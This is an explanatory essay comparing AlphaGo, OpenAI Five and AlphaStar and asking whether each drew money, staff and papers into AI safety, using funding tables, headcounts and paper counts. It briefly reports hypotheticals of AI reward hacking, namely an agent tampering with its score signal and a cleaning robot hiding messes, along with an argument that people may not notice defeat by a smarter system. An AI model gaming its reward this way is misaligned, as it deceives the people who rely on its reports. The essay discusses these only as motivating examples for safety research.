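# OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and AI safety investment after AlphaGo

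## What happened between AlphaGo and AlphaStar, and why are the results compared?

AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are computer programs that learned to play games as well as top professionals. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, built OpenAI Five to play the team video game Dota 2. DeepMind also built AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The two video-game programs reached professional level in 2018 and 2019.

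The laboratories themselves encouraged the comparison. During the week of the Lee match, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis discussed StarCraft as a possible next target because much of its map is hidden from players. OpenAI (2018), announcing its first wins over amateur teams, compared Dota 2 with chess and Go point by point and argued that complex video games are closer to the messiness of the real world. By that reasoning, the later results were bigger advances. Yet AlphaGo, unlike the other two programs, is reputed to have brought money and researchers into AI safety, which is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems.

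### How the programs learned

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a system by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. For example, a program that steers a simulated car might earn one point for every metre it stays on the road. At first it steers at random and crashes. After each run, the training procedure makes the choices that led to high scores a little more likely and the others a little less likely. Over thousands of runs the car gets further, without anyone telling the program how to take a bend.

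In a two-sided game, the reward can be as simple as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the program also needs an opponent of about its own strength. Self-play provides one by having the program learn from games against copies or earlier versions of itself. A noughts-and-crosses program that starts with random moves soon learns that three in a row wins. Its opponent is the same program and has learned this too, so the next skill worth learning is blocking, followed by setting up two threats at once.

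Imitation learning trains a system to copy recorded human play. An engineer might take a hundred thousand positions from human chess games, each with the move the human chose, and adjust a program until it predicts those moves well. This gets the program past random play quickly, but it also copies the human errors. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) argued that a system that learns from a fixed set of examples can only be as good as those examples, while in self-play the examples improve as the player does.

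AlphaGo used all three and added search, meaning that it looked ahead through possible continuations before each move. Go has far too many continuations to check them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of possible sequences at about b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a position (about 250) and d is the length of the game (about 150 moves). That comes to roughly 10^360. AlphaGo reduced both the breadth and the depth of its search with neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that engineers fit to examples. A "policy network" reduced the breadth by proposing moves. It learned to imitate human play from 30 million positions on an online Go server, and predicted the human's move 57% of the time. A copy of it then improved by playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself,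 until it won more than 80% of its games against the original. DeepMind had the improved copy play another 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained a "value network" to estimate from the position alone who would win. This estimate let the program stop looking ahead after a limited number of moves.

During a game, AlphaGo searched by running many simulations. For each move a in a position s, it tracked the average result Q(s,a) of the lines through that move, the number of times N(s,a) it had tried the move, and the probability P(s,a) that the policy network gave it. At each position, a simulation followed the move with the largest Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where the bonus u is proportional to P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)). A move with a probability of 20% starts with a bonus proportional to 0.2, which falls to 0.02 after nine visits, so the search tries promising moves early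 but keeps returning to them only if the results are good. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the outcome of one very fast playout to the end of the game. When time ran out, it played the move it had visited most. The search worked better with the imitation network's proposals than with those of the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suppose this is because humans consider a wider spread of plausible moves.

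Most of these parts were already standard, as Dean points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026). Go programs had used this kind of search for years. DeepMind added learned networks to the search, along with a lot of scale and careful engineering.

### How the three games differ

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. In Dota 2, two teams of five each defend a base. Each player controls one "hero", and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. StarCraft II is usually played by two people, who each gather resources, build bases and command an army. Its players distinguish macro, which is managing the economy and overall strategy, from micro, which is controlling individual units in combat.

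The table shows how the three games differ in ways that matter for a learning program. The Go figures come from Silver and colleagues, the Dota 2 figures from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), and the StarCraft II figures from DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019).

| | Go | Dota 2 | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a player can see | The whole board | The area near the team's own units and buildings | The area near the player's own units and buildings |
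| Timing | Alternate turns | Continuous | Continuous |
| Length of a game | About 150 moves | About 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions | Up to an hour, with tens of thousands of moves |
| Options at each decision | About 250 | 8,000 to 80,000 | About 10^26 |

Hidden information is probably the most fundamental of these differences. A Go program can start its search from the actual position because both players see the whole board. StarCraft players see only part of the map, so a search like AlphaGo's has no certain position to start from. A player who sees no enemy army may be safe, or may be about to lose to one just out of view. Strong play therefore depends on scouting, remembering what the scouts saw, and guessing what the opponent has done since.

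Real-time play causes a separate difficulty because the opponent keeps moving while a player thinks. In Go, Lee could take more than twelve minutes to answer AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, which the commentators agreed no human would have played. Looking ahead by simulation also takes far more computing time in a real-time game. OpenAI noted that Dota's game logic takes milliseconds to advance by one step, while a chess or Go engine takes nanoseconds. Neither OpenAI Five nor the simpler one-against-one Dota program that came before it used search. Real-time play also makes speed and precision of control an advantage, which they are not in Go, and this later led to arguments about fairness.

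Longer games make it harder to tell which decisions led to a win. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, so a 45-minute game has about 81,000 frames. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times a game. Training has to reinforce the decisions that contributed to a win, but a good decision in the fifth minute may not show a benefit until the fortieth. The same problem arises in Go, but with 150 moves instead of 20,000.

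These numbers are somewhat suspect, though, because they depend heavily on how engineers describe a game to a program. In 2018 OpenAI counted about 1,000 valid actions at an average moment of Dota 2, but the later paper gives 8,000 to 80,000 for the same game. Estimates of how much information a player must take in vary too. In 2018 OpenAI compared 20,000 numbers for Dota with about 400 for a Go board, a fiftyfold gap. Berner and colleagues compare about 16,000 with about 6,000, which is less than threefold. DeepMind's 10^26 counts every combination of units, orders and map locations that its program could express, and a great many of those must differ only in exactly where a unit goes. Dota also has over 130 times as many decisions as Go, but that does not make it 130 times as hard, because a typical Dota decision matters much less than a Go move. OpenAI acknowledged that most single actions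 in Dota have little effect, whereas almost every move in Go is strategic.

StarCraft differs from Go in kind, however one counts each game's possibilities, because it has hidden information and is played in real time. These two differences are enough to show that DeepMind could not simply have applied AlphaGo's method to StarCraft.

### The results in order

A milestone, in AI, is a publicly announced result in which a system first reaches a stated level, such as beating a champion. Six events matter for the comparison, one of them a defeat:

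- **9–15 March 2016:** AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul.
- **11 August 2017:** An OpenAI program beats the former world champion Dendi 2–0 at one-against-one Dota 2, on stage at The International, the game's yearly championship.
- **August 2018:** OpenAI Five, playing the five-against-five game, loses both its matches at The International, to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and to a team of Chinese former professionals.
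- **December 2018:** AlphaStar beats the StarCraft II professionals TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each; DeepMind makes the matches public on 24 January 2019.
- **13 April 2019:** OpenAI Five beats OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0.
- **30 October 2019:** DeepMind announces that AlphaStar has reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players.

Matching these dates against spending requires care. AlphaGo's strength was public knowledge some weeks before the Lee match, because in January 2016 DeepMind published its method and revealed that the program had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 the previous October. But the Lee match was the one people watched, with an audience that *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) puts at more than 200 million. The Dota 2 and StarCraft II results have no comparable single moment. OpenAI's Dota 2 results arrived over twenty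 months, with a public defeat in the middle, and DeepMind's StarCraft II results came in two announcements nine months apart.

### The claim about AI safety

Safety investment is the money, staff and research output that go to AI safety rather than to making AI more capable. It includes the salary of someone who studies how to stop a trained system from pursuing the wrong goal, but not the cost of the processors that trained OpenAI Five. Some work is harder to classify. DeepMind suggested in 2019 that AlphaStar's training, which favoured the strategies least likely to go wrong, might help to make AI systems in general safer and more robust. This was a hoped-for by-product, and counting AlphaStar's whole budget as safety investment because of it would make any comparison meaningless. Published estimates of safety funding each draw the boundary in a different place, so a total is hard to interpret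 without knowing what it counts.

The claim to test is that the Dota 2 and StarCraft II results affected safety investment far less than AlphaGo did. If true, this is at least a little puzzling. Anyone who gave money or changed careers because they took AlphaGo as a sign that powerful AI was coming sooner than expected would seem to have had more reason to do so after a program won at a real-time game with hidden information.

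One reply is that people respond more to surprise than to difficulty, and AlphaGo was very surprising. Silver and colleagues wrote that a win over a professional had seemed at least a decade away. But AlphaStar's success also surprised some specialists. In August 2017, David Churchill, a computer scientist who ran a StarCraft tournament for programs, estimated that a program would need five years to beat a human, though he acknowledged that AlphaGo had exceeded expectations. AlphaStar beat two professionals sixteen months later.

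The comparison assumes that AlphaGo's win caused a substantial rise in safety investment, beyond what was already under way in 2016, and that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar caused little or none. Either claim could be wrong without the other. If AlphaGo did not have much effect, there is little contrast to explain.

Both claims are about causes, and spending totals alone cannot settle them. If safety funding had doubled in the two years after AlphaStar, the game results might have had nothing to do with it, since donors had other things to react to in those years. If funding had stayed flat, the results might still have persuaded a few researchers to change fields without any grant-maker noticing. Totals and dates can show whether funding rose after a game result. Linking the rise to the result requires evidence that a donor, a researcher or a government named the result as a reason, preferably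 at the time.

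## How fast did AI safety grow before and after each result?

A careful count of AI safety spending covers the years around AlphaGo's match but stops before OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. For those later results, there are only grant records, headcounts and counts of papers. The main difficulty is working out which rises and falls are real.

### Spending from 2014 to 2017

The early figures come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Seb Farquhar. They cover organisations that explicitly work to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, the risk that an AI far more capable than people destroys humanity or its prospects. They exclude policy work on near-term AI and computer scientists who study related problems, such as software verification, for other reasons. Farquhar tried to count money in the year people did the work rather than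 the year a donor announced the grant.

| Year | Spending | Growth factor on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | |
| 2015 | $3.28m | 1.9 |
| 2016 | $6.56m | 2.0 |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5m | 1.6 |

Spending nearly doubled in 2015, before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. It doubled again in 2016, the year of the Lee match, and Farquhar expected slower growth in 2017. These four figures alone are not enough to identify the year in which AlphaGo won.

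Of the $1.53m increase in 2015, $0.70m was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that had worked on the problem since 2000. Another $0.70m paid for researchers at DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI, and $0.13m went to a new strategy centre linked to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2016 the biggest contribution came from a round of research grants that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, had awarded in 2015. Projects on those grants account for about $1.75m of the $3.28m increase, so over half of the growth in AlphaGo's year came from decisions that donors had made before the match.

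That figure depends on AI Impacts' assumption that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. If $1.75m is 37%, the grants came to about $4.7m. Counting all of it in 2015, when FLI made the awards, would raise that year's total to about $8.0m and cut the 2016 total to about $4.8m. A full recount would also add to 2016 the money that donors awarded that year for later use, such as the funding for a new research centre at Berkeley. Still, the smooth doubling in the table partly reflects the schedule that Farquhar chose. The award date is also more useful here, because a game result can influence a donor's decision but not how fast a university spends the money.

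The company figures are also rough, because Farquhar estimated them by asking around about how much time individual researchers spent on safety and multiplying by $300,000 per researcher. DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of whom had only just arrived. Several people had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from non-profits and universities, and such a move could raise a researcher's recorded cost about tenfold without adding anyone to the field. Spending therefore probably grew faster than effort during these years.

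### Two grants that dominate the later totals

The next estimate, for 2019, comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which puts funding for work on potential risks from AI at about $40m a year. Effective altruism is a movement of people trying to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can, and its donors supplied much of the money for AI safety in this period.

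The $10.5m forecast for 2017 and the $40m estimate for 2019 measure different things, so the almost fourfold difference between them is not a reliable measure of growth during the years of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. The AI Impacts series includes what companies spent on their own safety staff, while the 80,000 Hours estimate covers only donors associated with effective altruism. AI Impacts also tried to count spending by when the work was done, while most of the 80,000 Hours figure counts grants by when they were awarded. To get its 2019 figure, 80,000 Hours averaged grants from 2017 to 2019 and added a guess at what smaller donors gave. It describes the results as extremely rough.

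Most of the grants in that average came from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, kept by the foundation's main funding partner, lists each grant's full amount under the month it was awarded, even if the grant was meant to last five years. Grant sizes also vary widely. Six of the AI grants dated April 2022 ranged from $28,320 to $16.6m, and the largest made up 85% of their sum. A total for the AI category also misses a few relevant grants filed under other headings. Open Philanthropy filed its general support for FLI, between $100,000 and $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020, under global catastrophic risks.

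Two grants affect the yearly totals more than all of these details. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists a $30m grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in 2017, and one of $55m over five years to launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019. CSET studies AI policy alongside other security questions. The table shows how these two grants alone change the yearly totals, assuming that OpenAI spent its money evenly over three years and CSET over five.

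| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in full at award | $30m | $0 | $55m | $0 | $0 |
| Spread over the years of spending | $10m | $10m | $21m | $11m | $11m |

AI safety funding, counted by award date, peaks in 2017, the year after AlphaGo beat Lee, and again in 2019, the year of AlphaStar's announcement and OpenAI Five's win over OG. The timing alone does not show that either peak was a response to these results. CSET opened early in 2019, and a university centre of that size takes many months to plan, so the decision to fund it probably came before anyone outside DeepMind had seen AlphaStar play.

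Without the two grants, the boom almost disappears. Together they come to $85m, or about $28m a year over the three years that 80,000 Hours averaged. If both went into the average in full, the rest of the estimate is about $12m a year, hardly more than AI Impacts had forecast for 2017. (80,000 Hours made some minor adjustments that it did not itemise, so the true remainder could be a few million dollars higher or lower.)

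However, leaving the grants out altogether goes too far, because they paid for real work. Adding the $21m from the lower row of the table to the remaining $12m gives $33m for 2019, about three times the 2017 forecast. Estimates of growth therefore range from almost none to a tripling, depending on how one treats two grant decisions by one foundation. It is also unclear whether the OpenAI grant belongs in the count, because OpenAI was building its Dota 2 programs at the time and not all of its work was safety work in the sense used here.

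A statistical test on the foundation's totals runs into the same problem. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (2022) fits a straight line to the yearly amounts from 2015 to 2021, in 2020 dollars. The line rises by $9.3m a year, with a standard error of $4.9m and a p-value of 0.11. If there were no trend, totals this scattered would still show one at least this strong about one time in nine. The typical scatter of individual years around the line equals the standard error multiplied by the square root of the summed squared distances of the years from their midpoint. For seven consecutive years that sum is 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 28, so the scatter is 4.88 × √28, or about $26m, which is nearly the size of the OpenAI grant. If AlphaStar had led the foundation to give an extra $5m a year, the increase would be too small to detect in these totals.

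Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship, which supports doctoral students, is easier to compare across years because it repeats annually. The foundation lists $2.325m for the 2019 class, $2.3m for 2020, $1.0m for 2021 and $1.84m for 2022. Funding did not rise after the StarCraft and Dota results, but the programme is small and its size must depend partly on who applied. The foundation was not short of money, since *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* (Karnofsky, 2019) reports that it recommended well over $100m of grants across all its causes in 2018.

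### How many people worked on it

Headcounts avoid a problem with funding totals, which jump when one donor commits five years of money in a single month. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had three or four safety researchers, and there were a couple more at OpenAI and Google Brain. The main technical groups outside universities therefore had about a dozen people in total.

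In 2022 about 300 people worked on technical AI safety, meaning research on the AI systems themselves, and about 100 on governance, policy and other non-technical work. By September 2025 there were about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. These figures are full-time equivalents at organisations known for AI safety. They miss academics who do similar work without the label, and wrongly include some staff of broad institutes who work on other subjects.

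The same data produce a growth curve going back to 2010, which is fairly flat until about 2020 and then climbs steeply. The flat stretch is weak evidence that little changed after OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, because the data contain only one staff figure for each organisation, along with its founding year. The curve therefore apparently includes DeepMind's present 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010, and would look the same if DeepMind had doubled its safety team in the month after AlphaStar's matches.

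The founding dates are more informative. Of the technical groups on the list, five date from 2016, one from 2017, two from 2018, none from 2019, three from 2020 and nine from 2021. The lull is real but not quite as deep as it looks, because a list compiled in 2025 will tend to miss groups that closed or moved on to other work. For example, it omits Ought and the Median Group, which Timelines Wiki lists as founded in 2018. Seven of the listed non-technical organisations, including CSET and the Centre for the Governance of AI, date from 2018 or 2019, compared with two technical groups. If a game result in those years did lead anyone to start an organisation, it was more likely to work on policy than on technical research.

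The one snapshot for 2019 itself is a survey-based estimate by 80,000 Hours that about 430 of the people most engaged in effective altruism were working on AI. That is more than the roughly 400 people in the whole field in 2022, according to the count based on organisations, though the field surely did not shrink in between. The survey let people name several causes and report their own work, with no list of employers to check their answers against. Treating the two figures as one series would show a spurious decline, like the spurious boom in funding.

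The snapshot also covers labour, which the money series leave out. 80,000 Hours valued a year of one person's work at $100,000, which made the labour going into AI worth about $43m a year, slightly more than the funding. It warned that the $100,000 figure could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### How many papers they wrote

In 2020, Riedel and Deibel released a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, or AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They include a paper only if concern about such systems motivated it, and exclude any that its authors would probably have written anyway. They also separate technical safety from what they call meta safety, which includes forecasting, governance and policy.

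If AlphaStar had drawn researchers into technical safety early in 2019, their first papers might have appeared in 2020. But the number of technical papers from organisations with a safety focus fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop and warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. The count fell for most of the big contributors at once, including DeepMind and OpenAI, which suggests a common cause such as the pandemic or late reporting. Papers from everywhere else rose from 19 to 32, so the overall total fell only from 92 to 82. Blog posts and other informal writing rose from 125 items to 161. Some researchers may have switched from conference papers to posts, although a post is usually a smaller piece of work and the database covers posts haphazardly.

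An automated classification of papers accepted at major machine-learning conferences found 9 on safety in 2019, 26 in 2020 and 31 in 2021. The number nearly tripled in 2020, the year the strict count fell. But that was a rise of only 17 papers, and safety papers still made up just 0.7% of everything accepted.

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* finds about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022, with growth of 315% over the period, or about 33% a year. According to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), the yearly number rose from around 1,800 to over 7,000.

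However, growth cannot have been that even. Steady growth of 33% a year from 1,800 would give only about 25,000 articles in total. To reach 30,000, the four years from 2018 to 2021 must have averaged about 5,200 articles each, compared with about 3,900 under steady growth. Unless the rounded figures are very inaccurate, this kind of research grew fastest in the earlier part of the period, which includes the years of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar.

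That probably doesn't count as a response, because ETO's clusters of safety research include algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (planting corrupted examples in a system's training data). A program that wins at StarCraft gives researchers little reason to study gender bias. ETO's scope is also much broader than Riedel and Deibel's. Its *AI safety* page counts 646 articles from Carnegie Mellon University alone from 2019 to 2024, or about 108 a year, while Riedel and Deibel found 92 technical papers worldwide for 2019.

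### What a response would have looked like

A donor who decided to fund safety research after watching AlphaStar's matches in January 2019, or OpenAI Five's win that April, would need months to find recipients, so the grant would enter a database in late 2019 or 2020. If the recipients spent it at the rate AI Impacts assumed for FLI's grantees, most of the spending would come in 2021 or later. Companies can hire faster, but their safety budgets for these years are missing from the record.

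The same delay applies to AlphaGo. A donor who decided in spring 2016 to fund AI safety would mostly have paid for work done from 2017 to 2019. Most of the 2016 doubling in spending therefore came too early for AlphaGo to have caused it. AlphaGo's later effects could also appear in 2018 and 2019, where they would look like early effects of OpenAI Five.

If OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had prompted a visible response, awards would have risen in 2019 and 2020 across many grants instead of one or two, new research groups would have formed in those years, and more papers would have appeared from about 2020. The record shows little of this. The fellowship programme did not grow, and few new technical groups formed until 2021. The most likely sign of a response is the rise in conference papers from 9 to 26, but that growth had almost stopped by the following year.

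These measures can rise sharply when the field takes off. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and safety papers at the same conferences went from 48 that year to 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* also finds an especially big jump in 2023 in its much broader count. Staff at safety organisations grew from about 400 to about 1,100 in three years, and Britain and the United States set up government institutes for AI safety. Nothing comparable happened between 2019 and 2021.

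Recent funding totals are harder to establish. Commenters on *Historical EA funding data*, a 2025 update of the movement's grant figures, found that Open Philanthropy's public database might lack as much as half of that year's spending on global catastrophic risks. But single grants indicate the scale. Kairos, which runs training programmes for people entering AI safety, has announced $50m from Coefficient Giving over two years. That is $25m a year, nearly four times what AI Impacts counted for the entire field in 2016.

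Comparing growth rates also understates any effect of the later games relative to AlphaGo's, because the field had grown by then. An extra $3.28m doubled AI safety spending in 2016. The same amount would have added only 8% to the $40m that 80,000 Hours estimated for 2019, and it would have been undetectable in totals as uneven as Open Philanthropy's. A fair comparison has to use amounts of money and numbers of people, but the records for 2018 to 2020 are too rough to give either precisely.

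The totals can rule out a large, sudden increase of the kind that followed ChatGPT. AI safety still grew, though nothing in the totals links that growth to a game result. Governance organisations opened, broad safety research expanded quickly, and even the two large grants paid for years of work. Timelines Wiki describes 2018 as a year in which discussion and funding became steadier, with regular grant rounds and new research forums.

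Rising asset prices, which had nothing to do with games, are a well-documented cause of some of the growth that followed. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing funder of AI safety, increased his giving to between $15m and $20m in 2021, much of it for AI safety. Timelines Wiki attributes the increase mostly to a rise in the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, combined with a pledge he had made the year before. 80,000 Hours gives a similar account of effective altruism as a whole. The movement's committed funds had been growing slowly, because no new donor on the scale of Good Ventures had appeared, until the value of existing donors' investments rose sharply. Comparing only the totals for 2019 and 2021 could therefore make the effect of asset prices look like a delayed reaction to AlphaStar.

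## Did AlphaGo itself bring money and people into AI safety?

Some of the growth in AI safety spending in 2016 came from grants that FLI had awarded in 2015, so AlphaGo cannot have caused all of it. Soon after the match, Open Philanthropy announced in May 2016 that AI risk would be a major priority, and a widely read research agenda came out in June. A safety centre opened at the University of California, Berkeley in August, and DeepMind hired most of its first safety researchers at the end of the year. These dates alone don't show that AlphaGo caused all of this, and few of the reasons that some of the people involved wrote down have much to do with Go.

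### What was in place before the match

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argues that AI may become vastly more intelligent than people and could then wipe them out. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking spoke publicly about the danger that year. In January 2015 FLI held a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico and published an open letter about research priorities. Musk gave $10m for the research and provided most of the money for FLI's 2015 grants.

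OpenAI followed in December 2015. Its funders committed $1bn, and Musk, one of them, was interested in the laboratory partly as a way to reduce AI's risks. Most of that money was for building AI, so it does not count as safety investment. But OpenAI's founders acted while DeepMind was keeping AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui secret, so they cannot have been responding to the announcement. Timelines Wiki also dates the founding of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, another research centre in this area, to 2015.

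Farquhar's history for AI Impacts dates the field's rapid growth from the publication of *Superintelligence*. Two organisations did almost all the work on AI safety in 2014, and more than 50 had an explicit programme on it by 2016. Many of the new programmes were small university projects that depended on FLI's grants.

### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI risk

Open Philanthropy is the most important donor here because it went on to supply most of the field's grant money. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, had published a long criticism of MIRI in 2012, but by May 2016 he was calling AI risk an outstanding opportunity for a philanthropist.

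He explained the change later that year in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had taken the lack of support from AI experts as a sign that they knew of strong arguments against MIRI's position. He thought he knew one such argument himself, that advanced AI would probably be a tool people consult rather than an agent that pursues its own goals. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people in the field and began to suspect that most researchers had no particular counterargument and were just not interested. The foundation started a brief investigation in January 2014.

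Karnofsky describes the reaction to *Superintelligence* as the most dramatic reason he changed his mind. He had skimmed the book before its release, found its message very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of making a powerful system's goals match human values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the researchers he read used his argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference convinced him by early 2015 that the risk was real.

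His remaining doubt was whether the field still needed money, since Musk and others had just started funding it. During 2015 the foundation examined FLI's grant programme, decided to help fund it, and commissioned a survey of the field from the researcher Daniel Dewey. GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky had co-founded, published an early overview, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, in August 2015, five months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. Karnofsky's account of how his views on AI risk changed does not mention AlphaGo.

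AlphaGo could have affected the decision by changing when people expected advanced AI to arrive, even if it changed nobody's mind about the danger. A donor who thinks advanced AI would be dangerous still has to decide whether it will arrive soon enough to be worth spending money on now. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He defined this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He added that the foundation would not give the cause such high priority without this belief.

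AlphaGo was among Karnofsky's reasons for that estimate. He gave four examples of recent progress: computer vision, speech recognition, Go, and the spread of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) to new tasks. He qualified only the Go example, saying it was debatable whether AlphaGo's performance should have surprised anyone, given how much money and hardware DeepMind had used. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about which problems in AI remained unsolved and how hard they looked.

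Karnofsky had also been investigating the question for about a year by then, and wrote elsewhere that his expectations about timing had changed significantly during 2015. AlphaGo may have made him more confident, but he seems to have reached his view before he knew about it. His companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used an earlier DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games for points to explain the danger to non-specialists. He wrote that a much more capable system of that kind might learn to tamper with the signal that reports its score.

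### The research agenda, the Berkeley centre and DeepMind's hires

Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt also helped write the June research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It set out five problems that researchers could start on straight away and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to finish faster, or cover a mess instead of cleaning it up because its reward depends on seeing no mess. It might have too few chances to ask people what they want, try something disastrous while learning, or apply habits learned in an office to a factory.

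The paper's first sentence lists Go among areas of rapid progress, along with computer vision, video games and autonomous vehicles. The paper then gives three trends that make safety research more urgent: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, the move to more complex agents and environments, and the increasing autonomy of AI systems. AlphaGo is a good example of the first trend but a poor one of the other two. A Go program acts only on the board, so it can't cause side effects like knocking over a vase, and it is rewarded for winning, which is exactly what its designers want.

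The paper also responds to the debate Bostrom started. Amodei and colleagues complain that public discussion of AI accidents had focused on extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and they restate the problem in terms of ordinary machine learning. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* probably influenced the paper more than AlphaGo did.

Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, five months after AlphaGo's match. The match probably didn't prompt him to start it, because he had accepted the value alignment problem well before then, and five months would have been a very short time to plan and fund a university centre from nothing. He did learn from AlphaGo that existing techniques "may be more powerful than we thought", as he told Conn (2016) in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, since there was nothing radically new in the design. Most researchers had expected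 that a strong Go program would need to divide the board into separate fights, analyse each one and combine the results, as people do. Russell had been hoping for this, because AI will probably have to break up real-world problems in a similar way, but AlphaGo won without doing so.

DeepMind's hiring is the hardest case to judge. AlphaGo's success could have made the company more attractive to safety researchers, or made its managers more willing to pay for them, but this is a guess. Several of the new hires came from safety organisations such as MIRI, so AlphaGo did not bring them into the field, even if it brought them to DeepMind.

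### Who changed their minds because of AlphaGo?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, reacted more strongly than most. People sometimes asked him for signs that little time remained before very powerful AI. In a January 2016 comment reposted by user-inactivated, a member of the discussion site Hubski, he said after the Fan Hui result that AlphaGo was such a sign, unlike robotic cars or Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Other experts were more cautious. One researcher in Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) found the result very impressive but could not yet say whether it was as big as Kasparov's defeat.

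During the Lee match Yudkowsky wrote a longer essay, which FLI republished as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016). He used the games to illustrate several arguments about AI risk:

- **Hidden defeat.** AlphaGo tried to maximise its chance of winning, and the size of the win did not matter to it. Professionals therefore saw even positions in games that Lee may already have been losing. Yudkowsky suggested that people in conflict with a more intelligent system might likewise not notice that they had lost until the end.
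- **Sudden progress.** AlphaGo went from beating Fan Hui to beating one of the world's best players in five months. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AI turning evil to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked that Mars had gone from one inhabitant to overpopulation in five months.
- **Concentrated progress.** DeepMind got far ahead of everyone else without buying components from other makers of Go programs. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his side of an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected progress to be spread across many companies.

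AlphaGo weakened the first argument almost immediately by playing badly and losing the fourth game. Yudkowsky conceded in a note added to the essay that this partly invalidated what he had written. The even-looking positions might have come from a quirk of AlphaGo's search rather than from play too deep for people to follow.

AlphaGo may well have made Yudkowsky expect powerful AI sooner, but he had been working on its dangers since at least 2000. For people like him, it was a new example to use in arguments they were already making. Commenters in a thread on the forum LessWrong, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, debated whether MIRI would be more effective if it did AI research itself. Victoria Krakovna, a machine-learning researcher who was also already in the field and had co-founded FLI in 2014, told Conn that general AI might need fewer new breakthroughs than people had believed.

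AlphaGo did bring AI risk to a much larger audience. On the day of AlphaGo's third win, Le Roux (2016) reported in *Rise of the Machines* that experts thought it showed the need to keep AI under human control. Ten days later, Conn cited a British survey in which 36% of people feared AI would destroy humanity and 60% feared it would take over jobs. The survey came out in the same week as the match, so it does not show whether AlphaGo had increased those fears.

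The 2016 blog post *AlphaGo and Our Dystopian AI Future* contains the clearest statement of a changed mind. It begins with the blogger admitting to past scepticism about AI, "but now I am worried that AI might be for real". This is the reaction that people credit AlphaGo with causing, but a worried blog post is not evidence that anyone gave money or changed careers.

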